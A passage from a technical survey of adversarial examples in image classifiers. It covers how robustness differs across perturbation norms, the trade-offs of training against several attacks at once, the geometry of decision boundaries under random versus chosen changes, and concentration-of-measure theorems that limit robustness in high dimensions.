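The first tests of this weakness came soon after Mądry and colleagues published their paper. They had invited attacks on their MNIST network, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped that condition and used an attack that favours large changes to a few pixels. They computed the perturbations using only three undefended networks, but 99.6% of the altered images also fooled the defended network.

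The total change in those images averaged the equivalent of turning 58 of the 784 pixels from black to white. PGD needed nearly five times as much total change to reach the same success rate, so the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how much of a picture has changed. But a 58-pixel change is plainly visible in an image that small. When the average change was equivalent to 19 pixels, the attack succeeded on only 39.9% of images.

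Schott and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they searched for the smallest change that would fool the network. An ℓ2 change of 1.4 or less was enough to fool the defended network on half of the images, compared with 1.1 for an undefended one. But adversarial training made the network more fragile when up to 12 pixels could take any value. The defended network then classified none of the images correctly, while the undefended one classified 19% correctly.

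Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy on MNIST even at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, Schott and colleagues' version of PGD left 88% of images correctly classified, but an attack that uses only the network's predicted class left 37%. The threshold filters explain the discrepancy. A black pixel below the threshold has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction in which to change it.

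CIFAR-10 networks have a similar gap between norms. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but it classified only 16.4% of images correctly under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack, and only 8.7% under both the ℓ∞ attack and small rotations and shifts. Protection carried over better in the other direction, with a network trained on ℓ1 attacks keeping 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks.

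The robustness of newer networks still varies a good deal between norms. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks. He is an independent researcher testing his own software, so the exact figure needs confirmation. He also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that uses nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, 16 networks did worse on it than random guessing. That result depends heavily on the strongest attacks included, since a large enough change defeats any classifier.

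Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how the accuracy of 30 robust networks falls as the perturbation budget grows, in four norms. Under ℓ2 attack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. For example, a network trained on ℓ∞ alone and one trained on three norms swapped places beyond the standard ℓ2 budget. Under ℓ∞ attack, they found only one pair of networks that swapped places beyond the standard budget. An ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore a fair guide to robustness against larger ℓ∞ attacks, but a much poorer guide to robustness against other kinds of attack.

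The most encouraging results come from networks first trained extensively on other images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 such networks to six small data sets, using adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The tests included ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as well as ordinary damage such as blur, snow and compression. On two of the data sets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite pictures, the best network stayed above 80% accuracy on every test.

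Across all the networks, the rankings on different tests had an average correlation of about 0.8. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a network that adapts badly to a data set will do badly on every test, including clean images, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The rankings can also stay the same while every network loses many points.

### Training on several kinds of change

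One way to protect a network against several kinds of attack is to train it on all of them at once. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh ran all the attacks and trained on the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 61.1% of images correctly under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Separate networks trained on only one of these attacks had reached 71.0% and 66.2% respectively, so a single network that matched both could have scored at most 66.2%. The combined network fell about five points short of that limit. The computation needed to generate the attacks also grows in proportion to their number.

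Some loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input number, x₀, usually equals the label. Each of the other d numbers is mostly noise, with an average of +η for one class and −η for the other, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A classifier can use x₀ or add up the d weakly informative numbers.

Suppose one attack lowers every weak clue in a class +1 example by 2η, which is a tiny ℓ∞ change when d is large, and another flips the sign of x₀ in a class −1 example, which is an ℓ1 change of 2. Both altered examples follow the same distribution: x₀ points to class +1 and the weak clues point to class −1. No classifier can tell which class such an example came from, so its error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already described a conflict between norms in more general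 geometric terms.

The effect is less extreme on real images, as the five-point loss on CIFAR-10 indicates. Tramèr and Boneh caution that results on simple distributions do not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They had more difficulty with MNIST than with CIFAR-10, and their MNIST network reached only about 50% accuracy after training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, partly because gradient masking occurred again. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that most earlier methods on MNIST could defend against attacks in only two of the three norms.

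Recent methods have improved on these results, but accuracy against several attacks remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised sub-networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, it classified 18.23% of images correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it classified 39.65% correctly under these attacks and 73.58% without them.

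Accuracy averaged over attacks looks better than these worst-case figures. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports average CIFAR-10 accuracy over norm-bounded attacks and "semantic" ones, which make changes such as altering colours. Several methods of training on multiple attacks raised this average from 33.5% to between 51% and 52%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.9% to as much as 85.3%. But an attacker can pick the change that works best on each image, so an average understates the risk.

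A list of attacks drawn up in advance also leaves out combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both ℓ∞ noise and rotations, and it classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks when each was used alone. When the attacker could mix them, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

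### What protection within a budget is worth

Protection within a budget can be useful even if it guarantees nothing outside that budget. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A network that fails when each value changes by at most 8 levels also fails against any attacker who can make both those changes and others. A fixed budget also lets researchers compare defences, and without one they could not have used the leaderboard to track the progress since 2017.

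Adversarial training also gives some protection against perturbations larger than the training budget. In Hou and Liu's tests, the network trained at 4/255 classified 31.49% of images correctly at 8/255, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. Croce and colleagues list benefits unrelated to attacks, such as features that transfer better to new tasks and decisions that are easier to interpret.

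How much adversarial training helps against a real attacker depends on whether anything outside the network enforces the perturbation budget. Even if something does, adversarial training provides only evidence that known attacks fail, not proof that every attack will. If the attacker can choose the kind of change, the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network is at most 16.4%, rather than the 71.0% measured against ℓ∞ changes alone.

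## Why does a network that ignores random noise fail on a small chosen change?

An ordinary network usually labels a photograph correctly even when random noise alters every colour value, but a chosen change less than a hundredth the length of that noise can flip the label. Much of this gap comes from geometry, and a linear classifier is enough to show it.

### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It picks one class if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ.

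Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most ε. The largest possible contribution from number i is ε|wᵢ|, and setting δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) achieves this for every number at once. The total shift is

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the average shift is zero. Because the tosses are independent, the variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the size of a typical shift is about ε‖w‖₂, the budget times the Euclidean length of the weights.

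The two perturbations are equally large, in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. Their effects differ by the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 if a single weight does all the work and √d if all the weights have the same magnitude. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the average magnitude is s√(2/π). The sum of magnitudes is then about ds√(2/π) and the Euclidean length about s√d, so the ratio is

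√(2d/π),

or about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for a 224×224 one. To do as much damage as the attacker on a CIFAR-10 image, the coin tosses would have to land 44 standard deviations from their average.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because many imperceptible changes add up to a large shift in the classifier's score. The shift can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the largest change to any one input stays fixed. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% wrong when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. Changing the pixels of a photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a deep network.

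The account may also explain why the same altered image often fools several networks. If they all learn roughly the same linear function, the same perturbation lines up with all of their weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a strongly non-linear classifier, the figure was only 54.3%.

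### The signal adds up too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score itself also grows with the number of inputs. If an image's score is a distance g from the threshold, the attacker needs a budget of

ε = g/‖w‖₁.

Extra inputs lower this figure only if g grows more slowly than the sum of the weights.

To test whether a higher input dimension makes a classifier easier to fool, researchers enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by 51. A linear classifier made 2.7% errors at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the higher dimension made the classifier no easier to fool.

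They also built a problem that is linear and high-dimensional but has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right a weight near 1. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

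Even here, random noise is far weaker than a chosen change. A uniform change of 0.5 to the 5,000 pixels on the right moves the score by the required 2,500. Random changes of plus or minus 0.5 typically move it by only about 35 (0.5 × √5,000). High dimension therefore explains the gap between random and chosen changes, but not why the chosen change is so small, which depends on how much evidence each input number provides.

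Enlarging an image by interpolation mostly repeats existing evidence, so Tanay and Griffin's test favours their conclusion. More dimensions do make a classifier easier to fool in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, where each weak clue carries less evidence as d grows. A classifier that adds up the clues keeps its accuracy, but the change to each number needed to fool it shrinks towards zero.

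### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed this failure to deep networks behaving too linearly. Most image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into many regions and are exactly linear within each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to compute every point along a straight line where a network switches from one linear region to the next. They used this method to check whether a clean image and its attacked version share a region, as the linear explanation assumes. The two images lay in different regions, and the network crossed into a new region more often along the attack direction than along random ones.

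Linearity alone doesn't make a network fragile. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss around an image and makes the network much more linear. Penalising curvature directly made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. A linear function is fragile only when it is steep compared with the gap between the classes.

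The comparison between random and chosen changes holds despite this criticism, because it requires only that the decision boundary be nearly flat near the image, not that the network be linear.

### Random directions and the shortest one

Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an image with d input values to a flat decision boundary. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary. A random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√d along that perpendicular, so crossing the boundary in a random direction takes a distance of about √d × r. This is about 55r for a CIFAR-10 image and 388r for a 224×224 RGB image.

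Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this from flat boundaries to curved ones, and from single random directions to random subspaces. In a random subspace of m dimensions, an attacker who picks the best available direction needs a distance of about

√(d/m) × r.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to chosen changes for linear and quadratic classifiers. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest one that would fool the classifier, which on a large photograph may still be invisible.

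The result holds if the boundary curves gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary without crossing it. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their theorem requires κ × r to be less than about 0.2 × m/d. The smallest ball's radius must therefore be at least about 500 times the distance r for a random 1% of the dimensions, and more than 15,000 times r for a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image.

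The condition is strict because a random path is long. Over the path's length of √d × r, a spherical boundary of radius R curves away from the flat one by about d × r²/(2R), which must be small compared with r.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet. For subspaces with between 1/100 and 1/4 of the input dimensions, the average measured distance stayed within 10% of the prediction. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring its curvature κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundary looked nearly flat except where several classes met. They also fooled a network with a perturbation made only of faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

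Later work found similar behaviour for other kinds of noise and other subspaces. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived bounds for noise in several norms, and these bounds accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) sampled random directions within subspaces built from adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary rose less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, which is consistent with a square-root law but also with many others.

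### Reading the distance from errors in noise

The same geometry can be run backwards to estimate how close an error is from how often random noise causes one. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. Whatever the dimension, the noise component perpendicular to a flat boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance D, the share of noisy copies that cross it is

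μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Solving for D gives the half-space rule of Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*:

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The dimension d doesn't appear in this formula, but the noise has a typical length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than that distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, its length is about 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

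Ford and colleagues' ImageNet example is a photograph of a panda. When they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, a flat boundary with that error rate would be about 3.09 × 0.08 ≈ 0.25 from the original photograph (they give 0.246). An attack aimed at the poodle class found an error at a distance of 0.189. The noise has a typical length of about 31, more than 160 times that distance.

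An attack that could choose any class found a much closer error, at a distance of 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. A smaller share would mean the boundary bends away from the picture. The rule gave a good estimate for one wrong class, but that estimate was ten times the distance to the nearest error.

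In the CIFAR-10 example, the attack found the error at a distance of 0.159, compared with a predicted 0.081. That prediction is inconsistent with the stated error rate of 0.21%, which would give 0.115. The error was further away than either value.

For each image in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, Ford and colleagues found the level of random noise that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what it would be if the decision boundary were flat. This suggests that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from the errors in random noise, and that we don't need strange pockets in the boundary to explain them.

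In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) found signs that the boundary is curved by sampling noise on both sides of it. They measured the largest noise level at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the starting image's label. On a path from a goldfinch photograph to an attacked version, this level dropped abruptly where the path crossed the boundary. If the boundary were flat, images at equal distances on either side would tolerate the same noise. For the network VGG16, the tolerated level averaged 0.0146 for natural goldfinch images and 0.0011 for attacked ones.

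Part of that difference is expected, because attacks often stop just past the boundary. The abrupt drop is better evidence that the wrong class occupies a narrow region there. Bell and colleagues conclude that dimension alone does not cause the vulnerability. The input dimension was the same in all the tests on handwritten digits, yet attacked images tolerated more noise than natural ones in the simplest networks and much less in the convolutional ones.

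### How much of adversarial training's gain is better accuracy in noise?

Ford and colleagues attribute the gains from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 mainly to lower error rates in Gaussian noise. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies and used 200 steps of PGD to find the median distance from a copy to its nearest error. Errors were further away for the adversarially trained network, from Mądry and colleagues, than for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network also tolerated more noise before its error rate reached 1%. An isoperimetric theorem proves that a flat boundary gives the greatest distance possible for a given error rate, and all the networks were already close to that limit. To push the errors much further away, training would have to make them rarer in noise.

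The results for clean images leave room for another factor, and "primarily" is not a measured share. Adversarial training moved the nearest error further away than the half-space rule predicts, and its results deviated from the rule more than those of any other training method tested. Training on Gaussian noise improved noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance to the nearest error less. On images with shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, average accuracy was 59.3% for the ordinary network, 82.8% after adversarial training and 91.8% after training on mild Gaussian noise. If robustness to attack depended only on accuracy in noise, the noise-trained network should have been the most robust, but the adversarially trained one was.

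Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to this pattern. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Its threshold filters make its response to small changes far from linear, so the half-space rule doesn't apply.

Where the rule holds, a network can have an error rate on noise that would look negligible in most tests and still have adversarial examples within the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To keep a flat boundary outside that budget, the network must misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise of that strength, but for about 40% of test images it still misclassified at least 1 noisy copy in 1,000, which puts the boundary within 0.31 of the image.

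Measuring accuracy in noise also helps identify some defences that only appear to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that relied on disrupting the gradient an attacker uses, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Why random tests miss the errors

Estimating an error rate from noise works only if the noise is strong enough to cause errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often it does. Suppose a flat boundary is at distance D from an image, and a tester draws random perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R around it. The chance that one of them crosses is at most

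½(1 − D²/R²)^(d/2).

The expression in brackets is below 1, so the chance shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance is about 1 in 10 million when the noise is ten times as long as the shortest attack, and about 3 in 10²⁸ when it is five times as long.

They then ran the test on real networks. For each image that a gradient attack could make the network misclassify, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at various multiples of the attack's length. The table gives the share of these images that the network misclassified at least once. The first three rows are medians over networks that each separated two classes.

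| Test images | Input dimension | Attack succeeds | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

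Random noise rarely caused errors at twice the attack's length, and on ImageNet it rarely did so even at ten times. But it caused them far more often than the formula predicts. With a chance of 1 in 10 million per trial, 2,000 trials should produce an error for about 1 CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they did so for two in five. The attack probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. It searched along a single gradient direction, so the true boundary may often be closer than the error it found. If the boundary were half as far away, the chance per trial would be nearly 0.3%, and 2,000 trials would produce several errors. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

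Sutton and colleagues attribute the rarity of errors under random noise to a margin, a gap between typical images and the boundary. In one of their models, the two classes fill the two halves of a ball, and the boundary is the flat cut between them. Most points in a high-dimensional half-ball lie within roughly 1/√d of the cut, and random noise moves them towards or away from it by a similar amount, so noise causes errors at about the same rate in any dimension. If a fixed gap separates the halves, the error rate falls exponentially with dimension. A classifier with a small margin can therefore withstand random noise but still fail on a chosen change slightly larger than the margin.

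Training with random noise is also inefficient because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the noise has an average effect of zero along any fixed direction. Many noisy images are therefore no harder to classify than clean ones. When they trained a network on handwritten digits with a random change of plus or minus ε to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images, only slightly fewer than without the noise.

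Sutton and colleagues found that training on random noise did little to reduce the share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images and greatly lowered accuracy, whereas Ford and colleagues report a moderate gain in robustness. The two results may be compatible, because Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if an ℓ2 change of up to 5, ten times the usual limit, fooled the network. Noise training could therefore move many errors farther from the original images without changing the count.

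## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The geometry of a flat boundary does not rule out a better classifier that keeps its decision boundary far from every image. However, four papers from 2018 prove limits on that distance for certain kinds of high-dimensional data. Whatever classifier is used on such data, nearly every input is close to one it misclassifies, or at least to one it labels differently, so adversarial examples are unavoidable. The proofs depend on assumptions about how the data are spread out, which photographs may not meet.

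All four depend on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial probability. This effect is easiest to see on a sphere.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

A random point at distance 1 from the origin in d dimensions has coordinates whose squares add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical coordinate therefore has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.045 in 500 and 0.018 in 3,072.

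If the first coordinate points north, x₁ is a point's height above the equator. When d is large, x₁ is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, and 99% of the sphere's area lies at heights between −2.6/√d and 2.6/√d. With d = 500, that band extends only 0.12 above and below the equator. On an ordinary globe, a band with 99% of the area would reach almost to the poles.

The choice of north was arbitrary, so the same holds for every other equator.

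Almost the whole sphere therefore lies close to its southern half. Only 1% of the area is more than 2.3/√d above the equator, so the other 99% is within about that distance of the southern hemisphere.

### The shape that keeps errors farthest away

A classifier's errors could form a set of any shape, not just a hemisphere, and the isoperimetric inequality applies to all of them. In its classical form, it states that a sphere has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. Paul Lévy's 1951 version concerns sets of points on a sphere. Among sets that cover the same share of the sphere's area, a cap (all the points above a certain height) grows least when every point within distance r is added. A cap therefore leaves the most area farther than r away, for every r. The average distance from the rest of the sphere to the set is also greatest when the set is a cap.

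Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a limit on robustness. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere and a classifier labels a share p of them correctly. The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever shape the errors form, their average distance from a random point is no greater than it would be for a cap of the same area.
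2. Since √d × x₁ is nearly a standard Gaussian variable, a cap that covers a share 1 − p of the sphere starts at height Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.
3. A random point has an average height of zero, so it must climb about that far to reach the cap.

The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

The table gives this limit for two error rates. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

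| Input dimension | 1% errors | One error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | – |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

(The Gaussian approximation is rough at d = 10, where the cap with 1% of the area really starts at 0.69, and it fails there for rarer errors.)

The distance to the errors grows very slowly as accuracy improves. At any of the larger dimensions, making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the limit. To keep errors at a fixed distance D as the dimension d grows, a classifier must reduce its error rate roughly in proportion to e^(−D²d/2). For D = 0.15, the error rate can be as high as 4 in 10,000 at d = 500, but only about 5 in 10¹⁷ at d = 3,072.

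### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether training finds a robust classifier on an artificial two-class task where one is known to exist. Points in one class lie at distance 1 from the origin and points in the other at distance 1.3. A rule that compares a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can change its answer.

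With d = 500, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. They then searched for errors with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on the sphere and its true label never changed. On the inner sphere, this attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

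A distance of 0.18 is small compared with the spacing of the data, but not compared with the gap between the classes. Even the ideal rule changes its answer if an attacker moves a point outwards by 0.15. Strikingly, the network makes errors on the inner sphere itself, where every point has the same label, yet a sample of 10 million random points from that sphere included none of them. The limit would have allowed errors farther away, since a cap covering one ten-millionth of the sphere would be about 0.23 from a random point.

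When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions, the attack found errors only at 100, at an average distance of about 0.7. That threshold is only approximate. *Adversarial Spheres* (Zhang, 2018), a set of talk notes on the first version of their paper, puts the highest dimension without errors at about 60.

They also compared the theoretical limit with 60 networks, from four training runs for each combination of three designs and five amounts of training data. One design was an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. At every stage of training where the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the greatest possible for that rate. The errors in these networks could therefore be moved much farther away only by making them rarer, since changing the shape of the error set would add little distance.

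### Correct answers from wrong coefficients

One of the three designs is simple enough to show how such rare errors arise. The "quadratic network" squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + … + α_d z_d² > 1.

On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1. If some coefficient αᵢ is above 1, the point where axis i meets the inner sphere scores more than 1, and the network assigns it to the wrong sphere. On the outer sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1.69, so any coefficient below 1/1.69, or about 0.59, causes an error there. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1.

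With 1,000 hidden units and unlimited training data, Gilmer and colleagues got a perfect network. With a million training points, the network was imperfect, although it again made no errors on 20 million test points. For this case, the paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but a figure gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of about 10⁻¹¹. These results almost certainly come from two separately trained networks, since Zhang gives the figure's numbers for the network in the first version.

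A network can have mostly wrong coefficients and still be this accurate because a random point's length is spread over all the axes. Its score is close to the average coefficient, so values that are too high cancel values that are too low. For example, if 250 coefficients were 0.4 and the other 250 were 1.2, all 500 would be wrong, but they would average 0.8, and the network would misclassify fewer than one random point in a trillion. A typical point on the inner sphere has half of its squared length on the axes with the high coefficients. To cause an error, an attacker only has to raise that share to three quarters, which takes a rotation of 15 degrees, or a move of about 0.26.

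Training doesn't reliably remove such errors. Gilmer and colleagues initialized one quadratic network with every coefficient correct, then trained it. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss, while a few very rare errors barely affect it. A classifier can even be accurate without using most of its input. With d = 2,000, a rule that sums the squares of only 38% of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

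A different learning method, described in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018), does much better on the same task. It links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The inner points therefore form a single connected cluster, and the outer points have no links. Small perturbations don't change the links. A classifier built on this pattern fails on a share of points that shrinks exponentially as d grows, even when an attacker can move each point by up to 0.0375. This is consistent with the theorem, under which errors can stay at a fixed distance only if the error rate falls exponentially.

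The sphere is also a special case because all its directions are alike. To show how much this matters, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST's handwritten digits, made up of every image beyond a certain point along the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the images, but its average ℓ2 distance from a digit is 6.59, so an error rate of 1% doesn't by itself force errors to be close to the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. They reported an average of 5.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network, but Schott and colleagues' attacks later showed that this figure was far too high.

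### Beyond the sphere

Three other papers extended the argument. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved a version for any distribution that has concentration of measure. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treated images as points in a cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) treated images as the output of an image generator.

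The theorems differ in whether they apply to a perfect classifier and in what they count as a small change:

| Theorem | Assumption about the inputs | Does it bind a perfect classifier? | "Small" compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | No | The sphere's radius |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Not in the main version | The typical distance between two inputs |
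| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a cube | Yes | The cube's diagonal, √d |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of k Gaussian numbers | Yes | The typical length of an image, scaled to √k |

A theorem about the distance to the error set doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because its error set is empty. The error-free quadratic network is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that the result about spheres covers even an optimal classifier.

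### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar and colleagues start from the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set with probability at least one half. A distribution is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b.

Suppose a classifier's errors have probability μ, and μ is greater than α(b). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The proof is short:

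1. Let S be the set of inputs farther than b from every error.
2. If S had a probability of at least one half, all but α(b) of the probability would lie within b of S.
3. The errors have a probability greater than α(b), so at least one of them would lie within b of S.
4. By definition, no point of S is that close to an error, so S must have a probability below one half.

More than half of all inputs are now within b of an error, so concentration applies to this set as well. All inputs except a share of at most α(b₂) are therefore within b + b₂ of an error. The proof works without an isoperimetric inequality and without identifying the best shape for the error set, so it covers many more distributions, though with looser constants.

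For a large class of distributions called normal Lévy families, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²d), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and distances are scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart. The class includes Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres, balls and cubes. If a classifier has a fixed, nonzero error rate, a change of order 1/√d is therefore enough to turn nearly every input into one it misclassifies.

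Under other distance measures, the change can grow with the dimension and still be small relative to the input. Suppose that an input's d numbers are independent of one another and that the attacker may replace some of them with any values. If a share μ of inputs are errors to begin with, the share still out of reach after k replacements is at most e^(−k²/d)/μ. With 1% errors, about 3√d replacements are therefore enough to bring 99% of inputs within reach. That is 168 replacements (5.5% of the numbers) at d = 3,072 and 1,178 (0.8%) at d = 150,528. If only one input in a million is an error to begin with, 238 replacements are enough at d = 3,072. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

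The theorem shows that an error is nearby but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. For inputs with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the dimension, as long as the original error rate isn't negligible.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also give a version of their result for changed predictions. It replaces the error set with the inputs that the classifier assigns to another class. Even a perfect classifier has such inputs, so this version applies to it too.

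### Classes spread through a cube

Shafahi and colleagues represent each image as d colour values between 0 and 1, so all possible images form a d-dimensional cube. They assume that each class c is spread out within this cube, with a probability density that never exceeds some bound U. Because the cube has a volume of 1, U = 1 means that the class fills it uniformly, and a larger U allows the class to gather in a smaller region.

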